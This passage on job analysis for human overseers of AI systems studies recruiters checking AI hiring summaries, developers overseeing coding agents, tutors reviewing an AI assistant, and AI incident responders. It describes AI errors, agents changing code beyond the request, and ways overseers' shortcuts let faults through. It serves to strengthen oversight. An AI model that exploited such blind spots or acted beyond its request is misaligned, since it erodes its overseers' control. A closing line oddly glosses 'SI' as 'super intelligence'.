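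Frequency is a particularly bad guide to oversight because how often someone needs to intervene depends on how well the system works. If the vendor halves the number of serious faults, the recruiter will have to stop the system about half as often, and the task will fall further below the cutoff, even though somebody still has to be able to do it.

The usual remedy is to let a task qualify on importance or consequence, regardless of frequency. The O\*NET database works roughly this way. O\*NET's *Task Statements* defines a core task as one with an average importance of at least 3.0 and a relevance of at least 67%, and doesn't use frequency. Relevance is the share of respondents who say the task is part of their job. All eight of the recruiter's tasks would pass on importance, including the two that OPM's rule removes.

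The relevance test could still remove "stop the system" if recruiters who have never used the suspend control leave the box empty. The questionnaire should therefore make clear that a task can be part of someone's job even if she has never had to do it. It would also be sensible to keep any task with a consequence rating of 5 unless the analyst can name another person whose job includes it. If the recruiter's supervisor has the suspend control, the task belongs in the supervisor's inventory instead.

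Frequency is still essential for staffing decisions, and it helps with training too, although there the rare tasks need more attention. The recruiter will get better at comparing CVs by doing it dozens of times a day, but to get better at stopping the system, she needs the bank to arrange practice.

### Linking tasks to KSAOs

The analyst now lists the competencies the recruiter needs for these tasks. OPM advises against wording a competency as an "ability to" perform some task, since that only repeats the task. "Ability to review AI recommendations" would not help the bank decide whom to hire. OPM also considers qualifiers such as the "thorough" in "thorough knowledge" unnecessary, because they don't help distinguish good performance from bad.

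Each expert then rates how important each competency is for each task, on a scale of 1 to 5. OPM recommends treating a competency as linked to a task if its average rating is 3.0 or more. USA Staffing gives a completed example, in which reading scores 5 for understanding nontechnical documents and 1 for contacting people orally to get information. The table shows the links for the bank's recruiter.

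| KSAO | Type | Linked tasks | How the bank gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which qualifications satisfy a job requirement | Knowledge | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Hiring |
| Noticing discrepancies between documents | Ability | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Hiring |
| Keeping to a judgment when others want a quick approval | Other characteristic | 4, 5, 8 | Hiring |
| The errors this system tends to make | Knowledge | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Training |
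| Interpreting differences between rates | Skill | 6, 7, 8 | Training |
| When to suspend the system, and how to process applications meanwhile | Knowledge | 8 | Training |
| How developers train machine-learning models | Knowledge | None | Not required |

OPM's procedure removes any competency that has no link to a task, so it removes the last row. This analysis gives the bank no grounds for requiring reviewers to understand machine learning, though the bank may like the idea. The recruiter needs to know that the software misreads CVs with two columns, and she can learn that without knowing how it was trained.

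Under the same rule, the earlier cutoff could also eliminate competencies, because OPM links competencies only to tasks that passed it. If "stop the system" has already been dropped, knowing when to suspend the system is no longer linked to any task, so that competency is dropped too and left out of the training course. A year later, the recruiter may have a working suspend control but not know when to use it, even though the paperwork will show that her training covered every critical task.

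### Lawshe's content validity ratio

An analyst may want a stricter test of whether a KSAO, or a question in a hiring test, belongs in the final list. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed one in 1975. Each member of an expert panel calls the item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio (CVR) is then

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if exactly half do and +1 if everybody does.

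If nine of the bank's ten experts say that knowing the system's typical errors is essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.80. If eight say that interpreting differences between rates is essential, it is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.60.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how high the ratio must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They treat chance as a coin toss, in which each panel member is equally likely to call an item essential or not. On a panel of ten, nine or more members would then call it essential about 1.1% of the time, and eight or more about 5.5% of the time. With the conventional limit of 5%, an item with nine votes passes and one with eight narrowly fails.

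Under a table that Wilson and colleagues published in 2012, eight votes would have been enough. Ayre and Scally concluded that the table's critical values are too low, because Wilson and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a normal distribution, a smooth curve, without correcting for votes being whole numbers. Ayre and Scally advise against using that table, but found Lawshe's original values sound.

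The share of votes needed to keep an item varies unevenly with panel size. With five, six or seven members, the vote has to be unanimous, so one sceptic can exclude an item. Panels of 12 and 13 both need ten votes, and a panel of 14 needs eleven, so 13 is a better choice than 12 if the analyst can find another expert.

The ratio measures agreement, and experts can agree on something false. It doesn't involve frequency, so in principle it is less likely than OPM's cutoffs to exclude rare tasks. But recruiters who have never seen a serious fault could easily decide that knowing when to suspend the system is useful but not essential. If only three of ten called it essential, the ratio would be −0.40. A panel that included the technician, or recruiters from a bank that once had to switch its system off, might vote differently. The analyst should therefore record who was on the panel. USA Staffing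 includes a background form for this purpose, with questions about experience and education. The bank could add a question about how often each expert has seen the AI system fail.

### Staffing, training and minimum qualifications

The bank can use the timed observations to work out how many recruiters it needs. A recruiter works seven and a half hours a day and spends an hour and a half of that on referrals, reports and breaks, which leaves 360 minutes for reviews. At 6 minutes each, one recruiter can do 60 careful reviews a day. If the system makes 180 recommendations a day, the bank needs three recruiters, plus cover for holidays and illness.

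This figure depends heavily on the time per review. At 8 minutes each, a recruiter could do only 45 reviews, and the bank would need four people. Applications also tend to arrive shortly before a deadline, so three recruiters who can handle the average load could still fall behind in a busy week. The bank can then let applicants wait, bring in more reviewers, or accept quicker reviews. Of these, quicker reviews can most easily happen without anyone deciding on them, and a written figure of 60 reviews per recruiter at least makes the change visible.

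Deciding what to require at entry is harder. OPM's experts rate when a worker needs each competency, from 1 (the first day) to 4 (after six months). OPM recommends treating a competency as critical if it averages 3.0 or more on importance and 2.0 or less on this scale. Knowledge of the system's typical errors would score 1, because the recruiter needs it from the first day she reviews real applications, but hardly anyone outside the bank could have it.

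USA Staffing's version avoids this problem. A score of 3 means the worker must have the competency on arrival because formal training won't provide it, while a score of 2 means she needs it but will get it from training. The scale runs in the opposite direction from OPM's, so an analyst who took the scale from one document and the cutoff from the other would hire for the wrong competencies.

At the bank, noticing discrepancies and knowing which qualifications satisfy a job requirement would score 3 on USA Staffing's scale. The bank could make them minimum qualifications, perhaps by requiring a year's experience screening applications or a short test in which candidates compare CVs with summaries. The test seems better, because someone can screen applications badly for a year. OPM has agencies document any competency they use to exclude applicants, and the bank would need a similar record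 if a rejected candidate sued.

Sticking to a judgment under pressure is harder to turn into a minimum qualification. An interviewer could ask for an example from a previous job, but a recruiter who stood up to one manager may still give in when delays would make her miss her new targets. The bank would probably achieve more by changing the targets.

The training course covers the rest. It should teach the recruiter the system's typical errors before she handles live cases, give her some practice with rates, and include a drill in which she suspends the system and processes applications by hand. The drill would also test whether the suspend control works.

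### The 2026 oversight template

The task inventory describes one job at a time, but several people may oversee the same AI system. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting the whole oversight arrangement. It came from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and is meant for developers, employers, auditors and regulators.

The template has two layers. The task layer covers the work the AI system does or assists, the system itself and its known failures, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer covers the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. Several kinds of oversight may operate at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.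 For each kind, the analyst describes how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

Gaube and colleagues tried the method on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Co-authors who knew each field filled in the forms. In the hiring case, applicants record video interviews, and software transcribes their answers and scores their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

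A hiring manager oversees individual assessments and sees warnings about audio quality and transcription errors. A technician watches for changes in performance and fairness across groups, while a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are fairness issues. The hiring manager can ignore the software's score and assess an applicant herself, but only the technician and the compliance officer can stop the software.

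Gaube and colleagues report that filling in the template for this case exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers, where each might leave a problem to the other. They don't identify the two, and the completed form lists three overseers. For example, the hiring manager might notice a garbled transcript, assess that applicant herself and assume that the technician's dashboard will pick up the cause. The technician might see an average error rate within its normal range and assume that the hiring manager is catching the exceptions. The air traffic control form describes a similar danger between controllers and their supervisors, although in that case both can disable a malfunctioning system.

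The template is much like a job analysis. It covers tasks, knowledge and skills, authority and working conditions, and Gaube and colleagues found that answering it well requires people who work directly with the system. It also covers things a recruiter's task inventory could easily miss, such as failures of the warning software and how overseers report to one another. An analyst could start with the template to find out how many oversight jobs there are.

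The template doesn't replace the analysis of each job. It includes no ratings, so a duty that matters every day can look the same as one that hardly matters. It doesn't link skills to tasks, and filling it in doesn't require anyone to observe or time an overseer at work. The hiring form lists limited time for real-time oversight as a risk but has no figure for how long a review takes or how many applicants the manager handles, so an employer could fill in every field for a hiring manager who has 20 seconds per applicant. It also leaves all three overseers to rely on their training, duties and discretion to decide when to intervene.

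A task inventory could also test for the diffusion of responsibility that the template exposed. The analyst would give the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officer the same list of tasks and ask each to tick those in their job. If nobody ticks "stop the scoring software when transcription errors rise for one group of applicants", the task has no owner, regardless of the authority the form gives them. If all three tick it, the analyst still has to ask who would act first.

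## How can an analyst find out what overseers do and notice in practice?

The second task in the bank's inventory is to compare the system's summary with the original CV. Two recruiters could each spend 90 seconds per application on this, and one might catch most of the CVs the system misread while the other catches hardly any. They would differ in where they look, what strikes them as odd, and when they decide to stop. The task statement covers none of this, so a new recruiter could not learn it from the inventory.

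Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what people do and notice in their work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides the process into three phases: eliciting knowledge from experienced people, analysing it, and presenting it in a form that others can use for training or design. The two most widely used methods are the critical decision method and applied cognitive task analysis.

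### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, the analyst chooses one difficult case and goes through it four times with the person who handled it. This takes 90 minutes to two hours or more, according to *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a manual from the American research organisation MITRE. For example, one of the bank's recruiters might remember shortlisting a payroll accountant whom the system had recommended rejecting.

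The case must be one in which the overseer made the decision herself and affected the outcome. The first time she tells the story, the analyst doesn't interrupt. In her short account, the summary listed two years' experience for the applicant, the CV listed twelve, and she changed the recommendation.

Next, the analyst tells the recruiter's story back to her and asks her to correct it. Together they draw a timeline of the moments when she made a decision or her view of the case changed. Brown and colleagues describe a study of emergency commanders in which the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out its key scenes. The recruiter now remembers that she nearly confirmed the rejection before going back to it.

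The third time, the analyst stops at each of those moments and asks prepared questions, called probes. Brown and colleagues give examples such as:

- "What were you looking at?"
- "How did you know to trust the information?"
- "Were you reminded of any previous experiences?"
- "Did you have any competing goals or objectives?"

The recruiter says the summary listed a job title with no employer next to it. She had seen that before, when the software merged two columns of a CV. She also mentions that eleven applications were waiting and a hiring manager had already phoned twice.

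On the last pass, the analyst asks what would have happened if something had been different. The recruiter says she would probably have confirmed the rejection if the summary had included an employer's name. She catches a misread CV when the summary looks garbled, but she could miss a wrong number in a fluent summary. Her answer gives the analyst a cue to teach new recruiters and a good candidate for a seeded error, which is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it.

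The method has a serious gap when the job is to find errors, because a recruiter can only describe errors that she or somebody else noticed. If she missed a hundred misread CVs and nobody found out, none will come up in the interview.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

Applied cognitive task analysis is usually quicker and covers a whole task. Militello and a colleague published it in 1998 for practitioners who had not studied cognitive psychology.

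The analyst first asks the recruiter to divide her reviews into three to six steps and to say which need difficult thinking, such as judging or solving problems. The recruiter might pick comparing the summary with the CV and deciding whether the recommendation is justified, but not recording the decision. The analyst can then spend the rest of the time on the difficult steps.

The second part is the knowledge audit, a set of questions about what experienced people tend to do better than novices. Dominguez and colleagues include questions about noticing patterns that others miss, realising that an expected event hasn't happened, and adjusting when one's own performance slips. For each example the recruiter gives, the analyst asks which cues or strategies they use and why a novice would find it hard.

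In one optional probe, the analyst asks the overseer for times when she had to rely on experience to avoid being misled by the equipment. Analysts should always include this probe when the overseer's job is to review an AI system. If she can't think of an example after a year of reviews, the system may be very accurate, or she may be accepting its output without question.

In the third part, the simulation interview, the analyst presents a prepared scenario and asks the recruiter what she thinks is going on, what she would do, what information she based her answers on, and what an inexperienced person might get wrong. The analyst knows what is wrong with the scenario, so the interview can reveal errors the recruiter doesn't notice. The bank could give all three recruiters the same ten applications, four of them with misleading summaries, and compare what they say they look for with what they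 find.

MITRE also has a version of the knowledge audit for people who work with automated systems. Its questions cover, for example, whether users can predict what the system will do, can see what it is doing, and trust it to the right degree. Analysts can put these questions to novices as well as experts, which is useful when an oversight job is new.

### One row of a decision requirements table

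The analyst can collect the results in a decision requirements table, which has a row for each important decision. Dominguez and colleagues suggest columns for what makes the decision hard, the cues and background knowledge people use, their current strategy, and possible ways to support them. The row for the recruiter's decision about the summary might look like this:

| Decision | Why it is hard | Cues and background knowledge | Current strategy | Possible support |
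|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I rely on the system's summary of this CV? | A summary can read well and still contain a wrong figure; other applications are waiting | A job title with no employer; dates out of order; the software misreads two-column CVs | Read the summary first, and open the CV if something looks garbled | Show the CV beside the summary, with the source of each figure highlighted; flag two-column CVs |

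The current strategy conflicts with the task inventory. According to task 1, the recruiter reads the CV before she opens the AI recommendation. In practice, at least when she is busy, she starts with the system's summary and may never open the CV. The three recruiters could have rated task 1 as very important and very frequent, and the analyst would not have learned of the conflict from those ratings.

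These interviews take a lot of work. Interviewing each of the bank's three recruiters for two hours produces six hours of recordings. Dominguez and colleagues estimate four to six hours of transcription for each recorded hour, so transcribing these by hand would take 24 to 36 hours. They also need another week or two, with several people working full-time, to build the table. A bank would therefore want to reserve these methods for the few steps where the overseer's judgment matters most.

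### How much experts leave out

Skilled people do much of their work automatically and forget to mention it, so asking an experienced recruiter to write down how she does the job would be much cheaper but would probably leave things out. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured such omissions with surgeons at the University of Southern California. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had built from interviews with three other surgeons.

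On average, the experts left out 51% of the 27 action steps, 73% of the five decision steps and 71% of the 14 clinical knowledge steps. In later interviews, the same experts described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer used cognitive task analysis.

The study is small, and with only five decision steps, the 73% is a rough figure. The reference list also came from the same kind of interview that the researchers were testing, so it may omit steps that none of the surgeons could put into words. Still, the omissions are so large that basing a reviewer's training on one expert's unprompted account would be unwise. Even with prompting, a third of the steps were missing, so there is good reason to interview several people. Brown and colleagues report a usual minimum of three to five experts.

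There is better evidence that the extra detail improves training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies, which found a large average benefit from basing training content on cognitive task analysis rather than other methods. Trainees taught this way scored an average of 0.871 standard deviations higher (Hedges' g). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trainee in this group did better than about 81% of the comparison group.

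The benefit varied substantially with the interview method and the training context, and there were only 20 studies. The method has been especially useful in medicine, aviation and the military, where trainers can often find people with long experience and check their performance. It may be difficult to find AI reviewers with that much experience, and to check how well they perform.

Brown and colleagues describe a study of global leaders that accepted only people with at least ten years in senior management. The bank's recruiter may have screened applications for ten years, but she has overseen this system for only one. The bank also rarely learns how good the applicants it rejected would have been, so she could rely on a cue that doesn't work for years without finding out.

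The interviewer may not find out whether a recruiter's strategy works. Brown and colleagues say that a cognitive task analyst tries to understand how an expert reached a decision, not whether it was right. They also acknowledge that people may misremember a case or invent a better reason for what they did. Before the bank teaches a recruiter's strategy to everyone else, it should test how many errors she catches with it.

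### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first people to oversee AI agents as a regular part of their jobs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft too, and twelve of the 17 used agents daily. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four forms of oversight:

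- *Control in advance.* The developer sets limits and gives standing instructions before assigning any task. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete.
- *Joint planning.* The developer and the agent draft a plan, and the developer breaks the work into small pieces that are easy to test.
- *Monitoring in real time.* The developer watches the agent's actions or reasoning as it works, and stops it if necessary.
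- *Review afterwards.* The developer checks the finished code, tests it, and corrects it or sends it back.

A task inventory based on the phrase "review the agent's output" would cover only the last of these and miss the deny list, which might prevent more harm than an hour of review. An inventory based on a policy that required continuous monitoring would include real-time monitoring, which the developers rarely did. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually just glanced at it.

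The researchers suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through didn't work well either. One developer said that giving the agent the right context didn't correct it, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. For an analyst, "stop and restart the agent" is therefore a more realistic task statement than "correct the agent while it works", at least for the agents these developers used.

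The interviews also suggest that staffing estimates should include repeat reviews. When a developer asked an agent to fix a problem, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer felt obliged to review everything again. If one review takes 20 minutes and the code goes through three rounds, the job takes an hour. An analyst who timed only the first review would estimate a third of the staff needed.

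How carefully developers reviewed code also depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of code in a larger system, partly because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration prototype. That seems sensible, but a job description would have to specify what happens when somebody decides to use the prototype for real customers.

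### Four shortcuts in review

The developers talked more about reviewing code afterwards than about any other form of oversight. They had too much code to read, and much of it was unfamiliar because they hadn't written it. The researchers identified four shortcuts the developers used to cope.

An overseer may treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it did. One developer looked only at the plan and the end result, and didn't care what happened in between. An analyst would infer that somebody needs to compare the plan with the files the agent changed, and would add that as a separate task. To test whether overseers notice a mismatch, the analyst could give them work that follows the plan except for one deliberately added change that the plan doesn't mention.

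Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code, and several said that this works only if the tests are good. The important judgment is therefore now about the tests rather than the code. The reviewer needs to know what the tests leave out, so the inventory needs a task such as "compare the tests with the specification, to find requirements that no test covers". If the agent also wrote the tests, it could misunderstand the specification in both the code and the tests, and the incorrect code would pass.

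A third shortcut is to skim. One developer looked over the names and inputs of the functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Others skimmed the agent's explanations or asked it to draw a diagram. Skimming may work well for an expert who knows what a problem looks like, so the analyst should use the knowledge audit to find out which cues the expert relies on. The analyst should also ask which defects would leave no visible cue, because even a skilled skimmer would miss those.

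Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they lacked the expertise a task needed. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." An analyst would conclude that the role lacked epistemic access for this task, however carefully the person read. The remedy is a rule about who reviews what, so that somebody who knows Go reviews the Go code.

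Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This could help if the agents make different mistakes, but agreement is very weak evidence that they are right if both have learned the same misconception. The analyst would therefore want to know how often both are wrong on the same prompt.

The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can check, rather than laziness. That fairly describes the developers' situation, but it doesn't make the shortcuts safe, and the study did not measure how many defects each one let through. Its participants were also experienced and mostly worked at well-resourced companies. Developers who know less about agents, or who assign them longer tasks, may oversee them quite differently.

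Usage logs could help an analyst check such accounts. Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and a log of the answers shows how often the developer approves. A developer who approves 98 of 100 requests may be clicking without reading, or her deny list and careful planning may have prevented most bad requests. To tell which, the analyst would have to look at the two refusals, examine a sample of the approvals, and find out whether the developer had time to read the requests she approved.

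### When experts oversee work they used to do

The developers had mostly worked out their own ways of overseeing agents. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show what can happen when people start without any. Twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three, oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests in programming or psychology. Each person received 82 answers and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

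Most of the overseers began by marking every answer again themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and many felt the AI had added to their work. One psychologist knew the task was to oversee the system, but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

When discussing better approaches, some participants wanted to concentrate on answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to look for students who had failed by mistake. Some would have picked the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, though there is no particular reason to expect this to reduce harmful mistakes. These approaches would catch different errors, so an analyst should find out how an overseer chooses which cases to examine.

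The choice also affected how people felt. A participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students. Another in the same group tried to save students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. If an employer lets overseers do the kind of checking they prefer, somebody else has to look for the errors they would rather not find.

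In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each test, because it would encourage people to regrade everything. They kept only a button to finish the whole task. This could make the work less tedious, but it would also remove a record of which tests the overseer had looked at. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a log of the answers the overseer opened.

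The researchers derived twelve considerations for oversight interfaces from the workshops and SMART, an established model of work design. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. The considerations include varied work, feedback on the effect of interventions, and a clear understanding of the overseer's role. They are plausible, but the participants did the oversight task for only 20 minutes, and the researchers did not compare how many errors people caught with different designs in the workshops.

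### Motivation over three months

An analyst could describe an oversight job accurately, including every cue that overseers notice, and the job could still be one that nobody wants to do for long. The three-month study by Faas and Baum is the best evidence for this objection. Eight tutors who helped teach a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five student conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved.

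In workshops after six and twelve weeks, the tutors rated the task's autonomy as acceptable and said they could cope with its demands, but they also called it boring and tedious. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" and said the time itself wasn't the problem. Tutors saw their job as helping students, and reading old conversations didn't feel like part of it.

The tutors had good reason to doubt that their work mattered. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their comments before letting them affect the assistant, so the comments led to only one change during the course. In week 9, the researchers used recurring themes in the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. Until then, the tutors' comments had no effect on how the assistant behaved. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the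 tutors had almost no causal power, however motivated they were.

The tutors also lacked a standard to judge by, because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. One tutor said in the first workshop that commenting on the assistant felt "like giving an opinion". By the second, the same tutor had realised that their comments were inconsistent, treating a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in the next. Faas and Baum argue that an interface cannot solve this, because somebody in charge has to choose the standard. The missing standard is also a problem for cognitive task analysis, since an analyst could record every cue the tutors used and still be unable to tell a good intervention from a bad one.

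Along with the revised instructions, the researchers introduced five new features in the tutors' software:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery than before, and the other reported no change. But only one rated the task as more connected to other people than before. The rest rated it the same or lower, even though several tutors had praised the sharing page. Faas and Baum suggest that the page may have made tutors notice what was missing. Tutors also remained unsure whether their comments made a difference.

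The filter let tutors choose the most stimulating conversations, which they valued, but those aren't necessarily the ones in which the assistant did the most harm. Tutors might never read a dull conversation that contains a subtly wrong formula. The employer could let overseers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random, which would keep some of the variety without leaving coverage to personal taste.

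This study only partly supports the objection. It had eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks near the end of term, when their other work was also increasing. Faas and Baum studied how the tutors experienced the work, but did not test whether bored tutors missed more of the assistant's mistakes. Other research on attention during long, uneventful tasks makes that likely, though a tutor can dislike a task and still do it properly.

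Job analysis can also cover motivation. Faas and Baum adapted items from the Work Design Questionnaire, which asks workers about features of their jobs. An analyst could add similar questions to the task inventory. The bank's recruiters would then rate the frequency and importance of each task and also report how varied their reviews are, whether they find out what happened to their corrections, and how much say they have in how they work.

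The answers might well change the job. The staffing estimate assumed that three recruiters would each review 60 recommendations a day, which means six hours of nearly identical work. If the bank limited reviews to three hours a day and had the recruiters conduct interviews for the rest, each could review 30, and the bank would need six people who can do both jobs. It could also tell each recruiter every week which of her corrections the hiring manager had agreed with and which seeded errors she had caught. This feedback would cost much less than three more recruiters, but it would not make the reviews less monotonous.

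## What does the job of an AI incident responder require?

An incident responder, such as the engineer at the shop whose chatbot promises refunds it shouldn't, may have nothing to respond to for weeks and then have to act within minutes, unlike the bank's recruiters, who have applications waiting every morning. When an alert wakes her at two in the morning, she has to decide whether the problem is real, whether to wake anyone else, and whether to switch the chatbot off.

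The closest job that psychologists have analysed is in computer security, where response teams deal with break-ins, data theft and outages. These teams also work at odd hours, under time pressure and with incomplete information.

### A four-year study of security response teams

Researchers from George Mason University, Dartmouth College and Hewlett-Packard studied security response teams from 2012 to 2016, with funding from the American, Dutch and Swedish governments. Their final report, Dartmouth College's *Improving Cybersecurity Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Skills, Dynamics and Effectiveness* (2017), describes several sources of evidence:

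- 52 focus groups with about 150 participants
- an analysis of 28 multiteam systems, in which several specialised teams work closely together on the same incidents
- a survey of 88 professionals about the cognitive, social and character traits the job needs
- a review of more than 100 job advertisements, to compare what managers ask for with what the researchers found important
- a cognitive task analysis

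The interviews covered 17 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The organisations included military, government, university and corporate teams, as well as companies that sell security services.

The researchers classified performance by level (individual, team or multiteam system), timing (proactive or reactive) and phase (planning or execution), which gives twelve combinations. The engineer is doing individual, reactive execution when she reads the chatbot's transcripts after the alert. Agreeing in advance who may switch the chatbot off is multiteam, proactive planning, done by engineers, lawyers and customer service staff together.

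An analyst could use the twelve combinations to check a task list for gaps. Proactive work is easy to miss. Every manager the researchers spoke to said it made up an appreciable part of the job, but most teams mainly measured how they reacted to incidents.

### The incident responder in the NICE framework

The NICE framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, is the standard American vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs. It defines work roles through statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, including 942 task statements (NIST, 2025). For the incident response role, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists 29 tasks, 55 kinds of knowledge and 23 skills from version 2.0.0 of the framework.

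Nearly all of the tasks are technical, including identifying anomalous network activity, collecting intrusion artifacts and preparing after-action reviews. A few involve other people, such as coordinating response functions and advising law enforcement, but only one of the 23 skills is explicitly about working with others. Like the Defense Department's list for AI testers, this one has no ratings and doesn't link skills to tasks.

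The security team researchers had set out to correct roughly this imbalance. In an earlier paper from the same project, *An Organizational Psychology Perspective to Examining Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, Chen, Shore and colleagues (2014) observed that managers and team members generally considered only individual skills.

### Whether to act, and whom to call

When an alert arrives, the engineer first decides whether to deal with it. If she dismisses a real incident as a false alarm, nobody investigates it, so her skill at investigating doesn't help. The NICE role includes this decision under the task "Perform cyber defense incident triage", but doesn't specify what a responder needs to make it well. Dartmouth College recommends hiring for problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong), critical thinking, and the ability to put information in order.

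In *Identifying Expertise Gaps in Cyber Incident Response*, Nyre-Yu used applied cognitive task analysis to interview five experts about junior responders' work. Two raters then counted references to different kinds of expertise. Subject knowledge had the most references (169), followed by knowledge of the situation (161). A responder needs both to tell whether she can ignore a signal. The chatbot's engineer might know that a sudden rise in messages about refunds is unusual, but she also needs to know that the shop started a sale that day.

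Knowing whom to go to came third, with 126 references, compared with 75 for skill with software tools. These counts reflect what the experts talked about, which may not be what matters most. The two raters also often disagreed about how to classify a statement.

The security team study gives considerable weight to the same skill, the decision to call in others, which it terms "collaboration triggering." If the engineer wakes the shop's lawyer over every odd reply, the lawyer may stop answering the phone, but if she never calls, she could miss that the chatbot's promises are legally binding. In 80% of the focus groups, knowing who had which expertise was among the most important team attributes. Orlando and Shore, in *Building Better CSIRTs Using Behavioral Psychology*, recommend a simple board that shows what each team member knows.

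Calling someone in often means handing over part of the work, and responders make many errors during these handoffs. *Computer Security Incident Response Team Effectiveness* (2017), a Dutch study based on a literature review and interviews at five response teams, reports that handoffs are especially hard in large incidents that last several days. It also reports that analysts often don't record false alarms, so a colleague may investigate the same harmless signal again. A task list should therefore include recording why an alert needed no action.

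Trust between teams is harder to express as a task. Researchers at Dartmouth College found that analysts who think their own team is strong may be less ready to trust other teams. At the shop, the chatbot's engineers might discount a warning from customer service, even though customers will probably complain to customer service first. A job analyst could at least ask each team which warnings from other teams it acted on last month.

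Some responders rely less on colleagues. For *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response*, Schuster, Fausett and colleagues (2024) interviewed an expert investigator at a large networking company, where one person usually handled a whole case because handoffs were so burdensome. The expert thought that knowing the team might matter less than knowing the systems. This is one person's view from one company, but it's a good reason to find out how an employer divides the work before adding a long list of team skills to the job specification.

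The same expert said that deciding when to stop investigating is another judgment that is easy to overlook. An investigator could spend a year taking apart a piece of malware for no benefit. A finance chief's laptop may justify a deeper investigation than an ordinary employee's.

### What the study did not test

The researchers learned what experienced responders consider important. They don't report any comparison showing that teams selected or trained according to their advice handled incidents better. Dartmouth College acknowledges that good performance in this job "is not well understood", and that some of the recommendations had not been rigorously tested. It advises managers not to adopt those until someone has checked that they work. For example, it suggests hiring people who do well on short tests of memory and attention, but says an employer must first show that the tests predict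 attention on the job.

Such checks need a measure of performance, which many teams don't have. One manager in the Dutch study said, "we do not know how effective our services are." Teams commonly record how quickly they identify and solve a problem, but *Computer Security Incident Response Team Effectiveness* found hardly any objective measures of how well they handle incidents, and a particular lack of measures for teamwork.

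AI incident responders would have the same difficulty, and perhaps fewer incidents to learn from. With two serious chatbot incidents a year, the shop would need many years to tell a good responder from a lucky one. Dartmouth College recommends using exercises and simulations to measure people's best performance, in addition to their usual performance. The shop could hold a drill every three months, which would give the engineer practice as well as measure performance. However, people who know they are in a drill may be more alert than they would be during a real incident at two in the morning.

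### Incidents without an attacker

Security responders do much of their work on the assumption that somebody is attacking the system, but AI systems often cause harm without an attacker. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The data predate the widespread use of chatbots and AI agents, and journalists report some kinds of incident more than others, so the share could be quite different today. Still, the shop's chatbot may well be inventing refunds without outside interference, in which case the engineer has no intruder to lock out and no malware to remove.

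NIST, the US standards agency, plans to treat attacks on AI systems separately from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separate guidance for each in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists an update of the agency's main guide to security incidents as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.) Hengesbaugh (2026) says in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for cyber incidents but not many have updated them for AI.

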